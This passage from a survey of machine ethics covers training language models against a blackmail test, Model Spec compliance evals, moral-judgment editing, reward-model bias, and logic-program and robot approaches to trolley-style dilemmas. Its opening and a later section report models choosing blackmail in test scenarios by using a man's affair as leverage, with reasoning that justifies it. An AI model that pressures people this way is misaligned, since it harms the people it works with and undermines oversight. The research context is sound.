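A third dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, looked much less like the test. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the lookalike scenarios, which had brought the rate down to about 1%. The most important step in making the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer in light of the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

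Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why their better methods work. They also found that trained models gave different answers when asked about "Claude's" beliefs than when asked about their own.

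### Does a model apply a given rule to new cases?

The blackmail tests measure a model's general character, whereas *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tests whether models follow particular rules. It uses 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and a user asks for three. The reply counts as compliant only if it is a single haiku.

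GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7 against the Model Spec and a short note on what compliance meant in that case. An answer counted as compliant if the median of its five grades was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

Newer models follow OpenAI's Model Spec better, partly because OpenAI has changed it since training the older ones. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, but it graded its own answers. The test has fewer than three conversations per clause, so it provides little information about any single rule, and its everyday requests do not try to trick the model. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* also finds significant gaps in the evidence on whether models follow their specifications.

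### Changing a single norm

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tested five ways to change one of a model's moral judgments and leave the rest alone. Each edit aims to make the model end a sentence with a different word, for example replacing "dishonesty" with "creativity" in "Cheating on an exam illustrates dishonesty". The new judgments are deliberately unusual, because models already give the usual ones. Ripa and Davies used GPT-4 to help write 300 edits for each of four ethical theories. The table shows how often the model favored the new judgment.

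| Method | What it does | Original sentence (%) | Action reworded (%) | Verb reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fine-tuning | Retrains one layer of the model | 63 | 16 | 18 |
| LoRA | Trains small add-on components and leaves the original weights alone | 100 | 86 | 93 |
| ROME | Rewrites one association in the weights of one layer | 100 | 27 | 79 |
| SERAC | Sends relevant questions to a separate model | 100 | 75 | 73 |
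| IKE | Puts examples of the new judgment in the prompt | 100 | 81 | 57 |

Four of the methods nearly always changed the model's judgment of the original sentence, but the change did not always hold when the sentence was reworded. ROME ties an edit to the phrase that describes the action, so the new judgment usually holds when "illustrates" becomes "exemplifies" but is usually lost when "cheating on an exam" becomes "bending the rules during an exam". LoRA, which is also a form of fine-tuning, did best overall, so the poor result for basic fine-tuning is stronger evidence against retraining a single layer than against fine-tuning in general.

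The edits seemed to leave similar but distinct actions almost untouched, but the evidence for this is weak. Every method got the same score on the first measure. Its replacement tracks how much the probability of a word changes, so it can miss changes in the rest of the answer when that word was unlikely before the edit and stays unlikely. Ripa and Davies also call their test of side effects limited.

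The experiments date from 2024 and mainly use GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. They measure how the edited model completes a sentence, not whether it would help someone cheat. Some of the edits barely involve a norm. For example, one replaces "biodiversity" with "tourism" as the thing that funding wildlife conservation protects.

Training on many examples of the same value has much wider effects. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions about which people with different values would reasonably disagree. The training always favoured one side, for example the individual over the group. The models soon took this side on nearly every new question, even those about work and family, topics the researchers had kept out of the training.

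The models also got worse at answering from the other side when told to, mainly because they could no longer tell which answer expressed that side's view. Extra training in telling the two sides apart restored much of this ability and left the new preference mostly intact.

A norm someone might want to teach in practice lies between these two cases. For example, "Do not discuss a resident's health with visitors" should cover every visitor, every illness and every wording of the question, but should not stop the model from talking to the resident's doctor. Neither study tests whether training can give a norm boundaries like these.

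The developer can also state the norm in the prompt without changing the model. This can help a great deal, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol in NormGym. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) presents a way to train models to follow norms stated in the prompt. Each training prompt comes with a randomly chosen set of principles, so the model cannot succeed by memorising one set. It learns to draft an answer, criticise the draft against each principle and revise it, which leaves a record that people can check. The researchers evaluate the method on principles not used in training.

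### Recognising a norm that nobody has stated

Many developers train their models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. If it gives higher scores to answers that break norms, the models trained with it will learn to break them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested for this using the Moral Stories dataset, by removing the sentence that states the norm and checking whether reward models still preferred the action that obeys the norm.

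The Moral Stories dataset pairs a story in which a character follows a norm with one in which the character breaks it. Five leading reward models scored the norm-following story higher in 88% to 95% of test cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The test stories involve norms unlike most of those in the rest of the dataset. But each story includes the action's consequence, so a reward model could also do well by favoring the story that ends better. The dataset has also been public for years, and the models may have been trained on it.

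On ETHICS, the same five models scored between 70% and 75% overall. They did very well on duty, justice and virtue, but several scored close to chance on utility and common sense. The wording of the prompt explained much of the gap. On one set of common-sense pairs, the largest model's accuracy rose from 39% to nearly 100% when the prompt told it what to look for. A low score on such a test may therefore be due only to how the prompt was worded.

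### What a model calls right and what it says it would do

People often fail to do what they think is right, particularly when a friend or relative is involved. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests six language models for a similar gap between judgment and action. In each scenario, someone witnesses a crime committed by a person who may be anyone from a stranger to a relative. The researchers asked the models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would.

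On average, the models answered more than 90% of the time that reporting the crime was right, and equally often that they would report it themselves. They predicted that people would report it only about half the time. For example, when the culprit was the witness's best friend, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report a burglary but that loyalty would stop people from doing so.

Nobody has established how accurate those expectations are. Four people judged whether the witness should report the crime in 80 of the scenarios, but not whether a witness would report it. The researchers also warn that a model giving little weight to loyalty may suit some cultures better than others.

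The blackmail scenarios are a harder test than asking a model to state a decision, because the model has to act. In reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues describe as typical of models that choose blackmail, the model acknowledges that using a man's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, then argues that the stakes are high. Comparing what a model calls right with what it does in such scenarios would be more informative than asking it what it would do.

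### Is what people approve of right?

All these methods depend on the approval of crowdworkers, a company or the people who compare answers. If those people are wrong, the model will learn their mistake. The five reward models that did so well on Moral Stories also preferred stereotyped sentences about gender to sentences that contradicted the stereotype.

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, describes learning norms from data as dependent on luck. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and was posting abuse within a day. A system that learns the same way from better people may end up with correct moral beliefs, but only because its data happened to be good, and bad data would have taught it the opposite.

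Olson proposes giving such systems moral guard rails, a few very abstract principles that no data can override, such as one against harming others. The system would accept a norm as moral only if it could justify the norm by one of these principles. If a Twitter troll writes that people should hate some group, the system could treat this as evidence of what trolls believe and still reject the norm. Conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, have no such justification, and the system would learn them from people.

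To test for reliance on luck, Olson adapts a questionnaire that psychologists have used to study how people tell morality from convention. It asks, for example, whether hitting someone would be all right if an authority said so. The machine version has three steps:

1. Train the system on ordinary moral and conventional judgments, and ask it which actions are permissible.
2. Train it again with the judgments reversed, and add false exceptions such as "you can harm others in a coffee shop".
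3. Ask the same questions again. Its answers about conventions should change, but its answers about morality should not.

A system that copies its data will change all its answers, and one that has stopped learning will change none, so both fail the test. Olson reports no results from it. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained did switch sides, but on questions where both sides were reasonable, so this does not show how models would respond to reversed judgments about serious harm. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution training lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and was not meant to undo those benefits. Olson doubts that careful early training is enough, since later examples could override it.

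Olson considers the objection that the guard rails also come from people, namely whoever programs them. He compares it to the objection that an act is not right merely because God commands it. He answers that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of any one society, but he accepts that the problem needs more work.

The test also requires that someone can tell moral norms from conventions. Jiang and colleagues put both in the Norm Bank, citing recent work in moral psychology that finds no coherent distinction between them. If that work is right, the testers must decide which answers ought to survive, so the test measures agreement with the testers.

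Talat and colleagues' argument about debate also counts against guard rails. They quote John Stuart Mill's remark that what everyone believes in one age can seem absurd in the next. If later training cannot change a principle, it cannot correct one that later debate shows to be wrong. Rawls's method avoids this problem by letting principles and judgments about cases correct each other, but it lacks the fixed point that Olson wants.

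Even a principle that everyone accepts does not specify which facts make it apply, which is the gap McLaren found in the engineers' code. In Olson's example, a child who already values other people still has to learn what hitting a brother with a bat would do to him.

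## How can a program weigh actions it has not yet taken?

To follow a norm against harming people, a program has to consider what its possible actions would do before it takes one. Researchers have implemented this in several ways, including a few lines of logic about a runaway trolley and a small robot with a simulation of itself.

### Actions as assumptions

In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya treat each possible action as an assumption. Their system, Acorda, adds each assumption separately to a logic program and derives the consequences. It then uses integrity constraints to remove any solution that contains something forbidden, and preference rules to choose among the rest.

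In plain words, the program for the basic trolley case, with the bystander at the switch, looks like this (a comma means "and"):

```
may assume: watch
may assume: throw switch         if there is a side track

five die                         if watch
trolley turns                    if throw switch
one killed                       if trolley turns, a man is on the side track
five saved, killing unintended   if trolley turns, one killed
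```

One integrity constraint rejects any solution with no recorded ending, because the program would have nothing to compare. A second rejects any solution with an intentional killing, as the Doctrine of Double Effect requires. The preference rule then discards whichever action leads to more deaths. If the deaths are equal, it discards throwing the switch. Here both actions pass the constraints, and throwing the switch leads to one death instead of five, so the program throws it.

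In the footbridge case, the bystander can push a heavy man into the trolley's path. In one version, there is also a rock nearby.

```
may assume: shove X                if X is nearby

X on track                         if shove X
trolley stops                      if X on track, X is heavy
one killed                         if X on track, X is human
none killed                        if X on track, X is an object
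five saved, killing intentional    if trolley stops, X is human
five saved, killing unintended     if trolley stops, X is an object
```

Shoving the man would be an intentional killing, so the constraint rules it out before the program compares any numbers, even if five thousand people are on the track. The program shoves the rock if there is one and otherwise does nothing.

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote programs for six trolley cases, and in all six the program's verdict matched the one most people give in experiments. But they already knew those verdicts when they wrote the rules for each case, so the match shows that the programming language can express these judgments, not that it can predict new ones.

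Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, object that the programmer has already done the moral reasoning by specifying which outcomes count as intentional killings. This is only partly true of the footbridge program, which derives the label from whether a person or an object stops the trolley. But the first program labels any death on the side track unintended, and would do so even if the track looped back towards the five and only the man's body could stop the trolley. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this by writing new rules for the loop. A later version of their work replaces the labels with a counterfactual test.

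The rules also go wrong when the programmer leaves out a consequence. The first program derives "one killed" however many people are on the side track, so it would kill six people to save five. If the side track were empty, the program would derive no outcome for throwing the switch, because its only rule for saving the five requires a death. The first constraint would then reject the switch and leave the five to die. The programmer could fix each mistake by adding one rule, but only after noticing the mistake.

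### Adding probabilities

The people on the track may not all die. Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, let the program attach probabilities to its consequences and prefer the action with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. In their version of the basic case, each of the five has a 3/5 chance of getting help from someone. A person without help is sure to die, and a person with help dies with a probability of 4/10. Each person's chance of dying is therefore

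0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64,

and the chance that all five die is 0.64⁵, or about 0.11.

A program with precise probabilities can still choose wrongly if its list of outcomes is incomplete. The rule for watching lists only one ending, in which all five people die. Suppose the man on the side track is certain to die if the program throws the switch, and the program compares his death with that ending alone. Watching then results in 5 × 0.11, or about 0.5 expected deaths, so the program leaves the switch alone. But one, two, three or four people could also die. With these endings included, watching results in 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 expected deaths, so the program should throw the switch.

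A program can also use probabilities to judge an action that nobody saw. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, describe a jury that knows only that a man fell from the footbridge and died, and that the accused was there. The program estimates the probability of an intentional shove from evidence such as whether the accused was running and whether the bridge was slippery. It returns a guilty verdict only if that probability reaches 0.95, and new evidence can reverse the verdict. People have to supply the threshold and the figures that connect a slippery bridge to an innocent explanation.

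### One situation, several principles

Acorda's rules mix facts about trolleys with judgments about killing, so a programmer who wants to try another moral principle may have to rewrite the description of the case. Berreby and colleagues keep these apart in four modules:

- The **action model** works out what happens. It uses the event calculus, a logic in which events start and end states of affairs, and a state lasts until some event ends it. Some events are actions, and others happen automatically once their preconditions hold.
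- The **causal model** traces chains of consequences. A state is a consequence of the event that started it, and an event is a consequence of the states it required.
- The **model of the Good** scores each event. It multiplies the number of people affected by a weight for the group they belong to and a weight for the value or right at stake.
- The **model of the Right** applies a moral principle to the results and classes each action as permissible or impermissible.

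In their example, a doctor must choose between three experimental treatments. Out of every 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. The rest are no better or worse. But 30 of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the 30 patients it kills. The table gives the verdicts when the doctor's only value is helpfulness, which curing promotes and killing violates.

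| Principle | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing that has only bad effects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choose the action whose worst effect is least bad | Yes | No | No |
| Benefits must not be smaller than costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choose the best overall result (act utilitarianism) | No | No | Yes |
| Follow rules that do good overall (rule utilitarianism) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never kill | No | No | No |
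| Treat people as ends (Kant) | No | No | No |
| Doctrine of Double Effect | No | Yes | No |

Act utilitarianism permits only Gamma, which saves the most lives on balance. The Doctrine of Double Effect forbids Gamma because the causal model contains a causal chain from the deaths to the cures. This is an improvement on Acorda because nobody had to label those deaths as intentional.

The modules also make it easy to test how much a decision depends on the definition of the good. When Berreby and colleagues replaced helpfulness with the right to life and changed nothing else, the treatment selected by act utilitarianism changed from Gamma to Alpha, the only one that kills more people than it cures. This happened because their definition counts as good every event that involves people and doesn't violate that right. The 65 patients Alpha has no effect on therefore add to its score, which is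 15 + 65 - 20 = 60, compared with 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma.

Translating a principle into logic can change it, too. Kant objected to using people merely as means, but the rule for his principle forbids any action that affects people in a way the agent did not aim at. It would forbid a treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged. Berreby and colleagues say their translation is only one of many possible ones.

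People still supply the events, their effects, the agent's aims and all the weights. A single line of the program links Gamma's deaths to its cures. If the programmer had entered all 50 cures as direct effects of the drug, the numbers would be the same, but the Doctrine of Double Effect would permit Gamma.

### Simulating the next ten seconds

A robot can also find out what its actions would do by simulating them. The robot in *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) has a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts how each possible next move would affect the robot and others nearby. The simulator can calculate from positions and speeds that turning right would lead to a collision, so nobody has to write a rule saying so. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Winfield and Vanderelst) contrasts this approach with ones that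 verify logical statements.

Suppose a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot scores the danger of each move from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

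If every move leaves the person equally safe, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move least dangerous for the person. Here it goes right and bumps into her, because that is the only way to keep her out of the hole. Taken literally, the rule gives the person's safety absolute priority, so the robot would drive into the hole to spare her the slightest risk.

Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole 60 cm square. A second robot, which could not detect the hole, represented the person. Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible moves, each for 10 seconds into the future. These simulations used all the available computing time, and planning two moves ahead in the same detail would have taken about 900.

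On its own, the robot reached its goal without ever falling into the hole. With one other robot in danger, it left its path, headed the other robot off, and then continued to its goal, and it succeeded in every run. The researchers then added a third robot, so that two were heading for the hole at once. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, gives the results of 33 runs:

- The robot saved one of the two in 16 runs.
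- It saved both in 3 runs.
- It saved neither in 14 runs, although it had time to save one.

In the failed runs the robot "dithered", as Winfield puts it, starting towards one endangered robot, then turning towards the other and reaching neither in time. The two were equally far from the hole, so nothing in the engine's calculation favoured either. The engine also started afresh every half second, with no record of which robot it had been trying to save, so a tiny change in position could reverse its choice. The successes came about because chance differences between runs put one robot in danger slightly earlier than the other.

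Starting afresh does keep errors from growing, though. The simulator assumes the other robot will keep moving in a straight line, which is not quite true, and fresh measurements correct the error. A better design might keep the fresh measurements but also have the robot remember its choice. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots settle ties at random and then stick to the result. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing, because they thought ethicists should decide on one.

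The engineers also supplied the danger scores and the map. The robot could not respond to changes in its surroundings, so the simulator would have treated a second hole missing from the map as solid floor, and the robot might have steered someone into it. The method is also best suited to norms about outcomes, such as avoiding collisions, because a simulator that predicts how bodies will move cannot tell whether one of them is breaking a promise. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* notes that simulation can estimate consequences, but that it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows an ethics of duty or virtue.

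### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Some actions are harmless unless many people take them, so a program that checks only the consequences of its own action will approve them. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied another way to judge such actions, which is to ask what would happen if everyone felt free to take them.

This is different from asking what would happen if everyone did it. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but everyone is already free to become a dentist and few people want to. What matters is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, which the model calls n. It compares the total welfare when n people act, U(n), with the welfare when nobody does, U(0):

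P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × (U(0) - U(n)) + β)).

Here τ determines how strongly a difference in welfare affects the judgment, and β sets how far people lean towards approval or disapproval when there is no difference. With invented values of τ = 3 and β = -1, an action that makes no difference to welfare has a 73% chance of being judged acceptable. If allowing everyone to take the action would lower welfare by 1, the chance falls to 12%.

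The main experiment uses a story in which 20 people are fishing at a lake when a powerful new hook comes on sale. The fish can survive if one or two people use it, but will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook, and he knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others aren't interested in it, while in the other, they would all like to use it but refrain because they are worried about the fish. John's fishing does no harm in either version, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first and only 44% in the second.

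Participants might have inferred a norm against the hook from the others' restraint. Levine and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the others always refrained out of loyalty to traditional methods and knew nothing about any danger to the fish. 51% of participants approved of John using a hook when too many hooks would destroy the fish, compared with 93% when no number of hooks could. A norm inferred from the others' behaviour would have applied equally in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

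Berreby and colleagues' version of rule utilitarianism would miss this because it adds up the effects of the separate actions that fall under a rule. If each person's hook is harmless on its own, the total comes out harmless too. Universalization calculates the welfare of the whole group at once, so it can represent a lake that sustains two hooks but not twenty.

The model fits some people much better than others. In a further experiment, Levine and colleagues varied both the number of people interested and the number of hooks the lake could bear. They excluded half of their 700 recruits for failing questions about the story. Of the rest, 55% approved of John's action every time, 18% disapproved every time, and 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where enough people were interested to destroy the fish. The researchers fitted the equation only to this 27%, and the same τ and β worked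 wherever that point was.

A program using universalisation would have to estimate how many people want to do something they are not doing, and predict what would happen if they all did. If its model left out the collapse of the fish population, it would allow everyone to use the hook. It would also need a way to choose how to describe the action being universalised. Letting anyone use the hook would destroy the fish population, but letting anyone named John use it probably wouldn't, and Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose between such descriptions. One advantage over learning from examples is that the method can produce a new norm, such as "do not use the hook", before anybody has judged a case or punished a breach.

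### Can language models fill in the consequences?

Writing formal statements of what follows from what is slow, and researchers have begun to give some of this work to language models. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a user describes a fact or rule in plain English, a language model translates it into a candidate formal statement, and a separate logic engine does the reasoning. When the model answers questions about a scenario, the software checks its quotations against the source documents. *LLM+AL* (2025) combines language models with action languages, which are formal languages for describing what actions change. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) combines language models with the event calculus and learned rules. These are general tools, but they handle cases like the trolley and the three treatments.

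Checking that a translation is accurate is easier than checking that the user's description is complete. If the user wrote "a man is standing on the side track" when there were six men, a program given a faithful translation would still reach the wrong answer.

A language model could also predict an action's consequences itself, without formal rules. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers disagree about whether language models have a world model, an internal representation that would let them simulate actions before taking them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that models that generate text piece by piece lack one in principle, but the survey reports evidence on both sides, most of it about spatial tasks such as finding a route. It adds that prediction matters most when an action cannot be undone, because the agent cannot correct a mistake afterward.

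## How can a program use a counterfactual to tell a means from a side effect?

To apply the Doctrine of Double Effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya's first trolley programs needed a programmer to write rules about which killings were intentional. Their *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* replaces those rules with a counterfactual test. Suppose an action achieves its goal but also does harm. If the goal would not have been achieved without the harm, the harm was a means, and the action is impermissible. If the goal would have been achieved anyway, the harm was a side effect, and the action passes the test.

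They aim to show that a logic program can express the doctrine and reproduce its supporters' verdicts. They do not defend the doctrine or try to resolve the dilemmas it applies to, since philosophers disagree about them.

### Why a rule is not enough

Suppose a program has one rule, "the war ends if terror spreads". If the program is told that the war has ended, it can work backwards to infer that terror spread. But the rule alone doesn't settle whether the war would have gone on without the terror. Standard logic counts "if p, then q" as true whenever p is false, and the "if" part of a counterfactual describes something that did not happen. "If terror had not spread, the war would have gone on" would therefore count as true, but so would "if terror had not spread, the war would have ended". The program first has to make the "if" part true and then see what follows.

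Pereira and Saptawijaya do this with Pearl's three steps, using rules in place of equations and leaving out probabilities.

1. **Abduction.** The program takes the observed facts, including the harm and the achieved goal, and looks for assumptions that explain them. It adds the explanation to its rules.
2. **Intervention.** The program rewrites its rules so that it can force an event E to be true or false. Every rule that concludes E gets the extra condition "not make_not(E)", and a new rule reads "E if make(E)". Adding make_not(E) then disables every rule that would produce E, and adding make(E) produces E whatever its usual causes. The other rules stay as they were.
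3. **Prediction.** The program derives the consequences of the altered rules. The counterfactual holds if its conclusion is among them and they break no integrity constraint.

The answer to a counterfactual can depend on the first step, in which the program explains what was observed. Suppose a storm brings lightning and blows dry leaves to the ground. The lightning can then start a forest fire, and so can a barbecue. If somebody sees the lightning, the leaves and the fire, a storm alone explains all three, but so does a storm together with a barbecue. Without the lightning, there would have been no fire if there was only a storm, but the forest would have burned anyway if there was also a barbecue. The program therefore needs to either choose between the explanations, for example by preferring the one with fewer assumptions, or check the counterfactual under each of them.

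Pereira and Saptawijaya built a prototype called Qualm, which uses time stamps to keep real and imagined events apart. In the forest example, the storm happens at time 1 and the present is time 2. Qualm inserts "no lightning" at time 1.01, checks whether there is still a fire at time 2, and can then cancel the change at time 1.02. It never deletes a rule, so it can return to the real facts and use the original rules to explain them.

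In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya also suggest running the procedure in reverse. Given a bad outcome, the program would search for a change that would have prevented it, which would answer "What could I have done?"

### Two bombing raids

The test's main examples are two wartime raids that kill the same number of civilians. A terror bomber attacks civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Supporters of the Doctrine of Double Effect usually condemn the terror raid but think the tactical raid may be permissible.

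In plain words, the program for the terror raid looks like this:

```
may assume: terror raid

bombs hit civilian target    if terror raid
civilians die                if bombs hit civilian target
terror spreads               if civilians die
war ends                     if terror spreads
```

The observed facts are that civilians died and the war ended. Only the terror raid explains them, so the program adds it as a fact. It then changes the second rule to "civilians die if bombs hit civilian target, not make_not(civilians die)" and adds make_not(civilians die). The raid still takes place and the bombs still hit their target, but no civilians die. Terror therefore doesn't spread, so the war doesn't end. Since the counterfactual "if no civilians had died, the war would not have ended" holds, the deaths were a means to ending the war, and the raid is impermissible.

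The tactical raid has a different structure:

```
may assume: tactical raid

bombs hit military target    if tactical raid
civilians die                if tactical raid
war ends                     if bombs hit military target
```

The program again explains the facts by assuming the raid, then prevents the deaths. The bombs still hit the military target, so the war still ends. The counterfactual fails, so the deaths were a side effect and the raid is permissible.

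The intervention is essential. If the program instead supposed that no civilians had died and looked for an explanation, it would infer that there had been no raid, because under its rules a raid always kills civilians. Without a raid, the war would not have ended, so the tactical bomber would seem to have used the deaths as a means.

In another example, two allied countries carry out a terror bombing together, and the deaths caused by either country are enough to spread terror and end the war. Pereira and Saptawijaya treat the allies as a single agent and ask what would have happened if none of the deaths had occurred. The war would have continued, so the deaths were a means of ending it and the bombing is impermissible. If the program tested each country separately, the other country's victims would still spread terror and end the war, so the program would wrongly classify each country's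 killings as a side effect.

### The track that loops back

The Loop Case, devised by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, is harder for the doctrine. A trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can divert it onto a side track that loops back towards them. A man on the loop is heavy enough to stop the trolley, but the collision would kill him.

```
may assume: divert trolley

man on loop
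trolley on loop     if divert trolley
trolley hits man    if trolley on loop, man on loop
five saved          if trolley hits man
```

If the program prevents the trolley from hitting the man, the five die. Hitting him is therefore a means of saving them, so the Doctrine of Double Effect forbids diverting the trolley.

Many philosophers disagree with that verdict. Thomson doubted that an extra bit of track could make a moral difference, and concluded that the doctrine should be rejected. The public is more divided. In *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, Otsuka (2008) reports that about 90% of respondents to an online test thought it permissible to divert the trolley onto an ordinary side track, but only about half thought so in a case modelled on the Loop.

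Frances Kamm proposed the Doctrine of Triple Effect to explain why diverting the trolley might be permissible. It distinguishes doing something in order to bring about an effect from doing it because the effect will occur. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) gives Kamm's example of friends who throw a party to have fun. They would not throw it if they had to clean up alone, but they expect their guests to feel indebted and help. They throw the party because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Kamm argues that someone can likewise divert the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him.

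Pereira and Saptawijaya represent this doctrine with a second counterfactual, "if nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him". In the Loop Case, the man is already on the track, and the program cannot explain a push that never happened. The counterfactual fails, which they take to show that no deliberate action put him in the trolley's path. In the Loop-Push Case, the loop starts empty and the agent also pushes a man onto it. The program replaces the fact "man on loop" with the rule "man on loop if push man". If it then prevents the push, the trolley doesn't hit him, so the counterfactual holds.

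| | Loop | Loop-Push |
|---|---|---|
| If the trolley had not hit the man, the five would not have been saved | Holds | Holds |
| If nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him | Fails | Holds |
| Doctrine of Double Effect | Forbids | Forbids |
| Doctrine of Triple Effect | Permits | Forbids |

These verdicts match the ones in the literature, but the second counterfactual is a poor substitute for Kamm's distinction. It tests whether the agent put the victim in danger, while the distinction concerns the agent's reasons. For the terror bomber, the equivalent question is whether the civilians would have died if the bomber had not moved them into the city. Since the bomber never moved them, the counterfactual fails, and the test would permit a raid whose only purpose is to frighten the enemy with their deaths.

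The distinction may not apply to the Loop Case. Kamm can apply it only by describing the agent's goal as stopping the trolley from hitting the five from the front, with the danger from behind as a further problem that the man's body happens to solve. Liao finds this implausible because the agent has the same reason to protect the five from either direction. Liao also questions whether the distinction matters morally, since even the party hosts seem to take advantage of their friends. According to Otsuka, Kamm also raises problems for the doctrine and does not endorse it without qualification.

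### A backup route to victory

In the terror-bombing program, the war can end in only one way. A simple check, which Pereira and Saptawijaya did not run, is to add another. Suppose an ally is ready to cut off the enemy's fuel if the raid fails to spread terror:

```
fuel runs out    if not terror spreads
war ends         if fuel runs out
```

The actual events are the same as before. The raid kills civilians, terror spreads, and the war ends without the ally's help. But when the program prevents the deaths, terror doesn't spread, so the ally cuts off the fuel and the war ends anyway. The counterfactual now fails, so the program classifies the deaths as a side effect. Yet the bomber has the same plan as before, and the deaths still ended the war.

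This is a case of preemption, in which one cause brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a standard example. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle. If she had not thrown it, Billy would have broken the bottle with his, so the simple counterfactual test fails to identify her throw as the cause, even though she clearly broke the bottle. Preemption also causes trouble for programs that measure harm.

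The paper uses Halpern and Pearl's definition of cause, which handles such cases. When the program tests what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown, it may hold other facts as they actually were, including the fact that Billy did not throw. The bottle then stays whole, so Suzy's throw was a cause. In the bombing program, if the fact that the fuel did not run out is held fixed, the war continues when the deaths are removed, so the deaths count as a means again. The tactical raid still passes whichever facts are held fixed, because no rule in its program leads from the deaths to the end of the war.

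A supporter of the doctrine could reply that the backup makes the raid easier to condemn, because the traditional doctrine also requires a proportionately grave reason for allowing harm, and there is none if the war would have ended anyway. That may well rule out the raid, but the program still misclassifies the deaths. The reply is also weaker if cutting off the fuel would have killed many people, since the bomber could then argue that the raid prevented something worse. The programmer could then describe the goal as "end the war without cutting off the fuel", and the simple counterfactual would hold, but the verdict would depend on how precisely the programmer had described the goal.

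### Dead, or apparently dead?

McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses an objection by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. The terror bomber needs the enemy government to believe that the civilians are dead. If they were secretly safe in deep shelters until the surrender, the plan would work just as well. Strictly speaking, then, the bomber need only intend them to appear dead. This is the problem of closeness that Foot's cave explorers raise, and it takes only one new rule and one changed rule to reproduce it in the original program:

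```
bombs hit civilian target    if terror raid
civilians die                if bombs hit civilian target
civilians appear dead        if bombs hit civilian target
terror spreads               if civilians appear dead
war ends                     if terror spreads
```

In the counterfactual where the program prevents the deaths, the bombs still hit the target and the civilians still appear dead. Terror still spreads and the war still ends, so the program classifies the deaths as a side effect. Halpern and Pearl's definition doesn't help, because no rule leads from the deaths to the end of the war.

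One reply is that the civilians appear dead because they are dead. If the third rule read "civilians appear dead if civilians die", the counterfactual would hold again. McMahan considers this reply, along with Foot's suggestion that killing people is too close to making them appear dead for an agent to intend only one. But both replies also rule out some killings that supporters of the doctrine want to allow. Suppose someone can stop a murderous attacker only with a flame-thrower. Many supporters hold that the defender can intend only to stop the attacker, while knowing that the flames will kill him. If killing the civilians is a means of making them appear dead, killing the attacker looks like a means of stopping him too.

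McMahan thinks a revision by Warren Quinn is more promising. Quinn asks whether the agent deliberately involves people in a plan in a way that serves the agent's purpose and harms them. The terror bomber at least intends the explosion to strike the civilians. If the program represented that strike as a separate step, before both the deaths and the appearance of death, preventing it would stop the war from ending.

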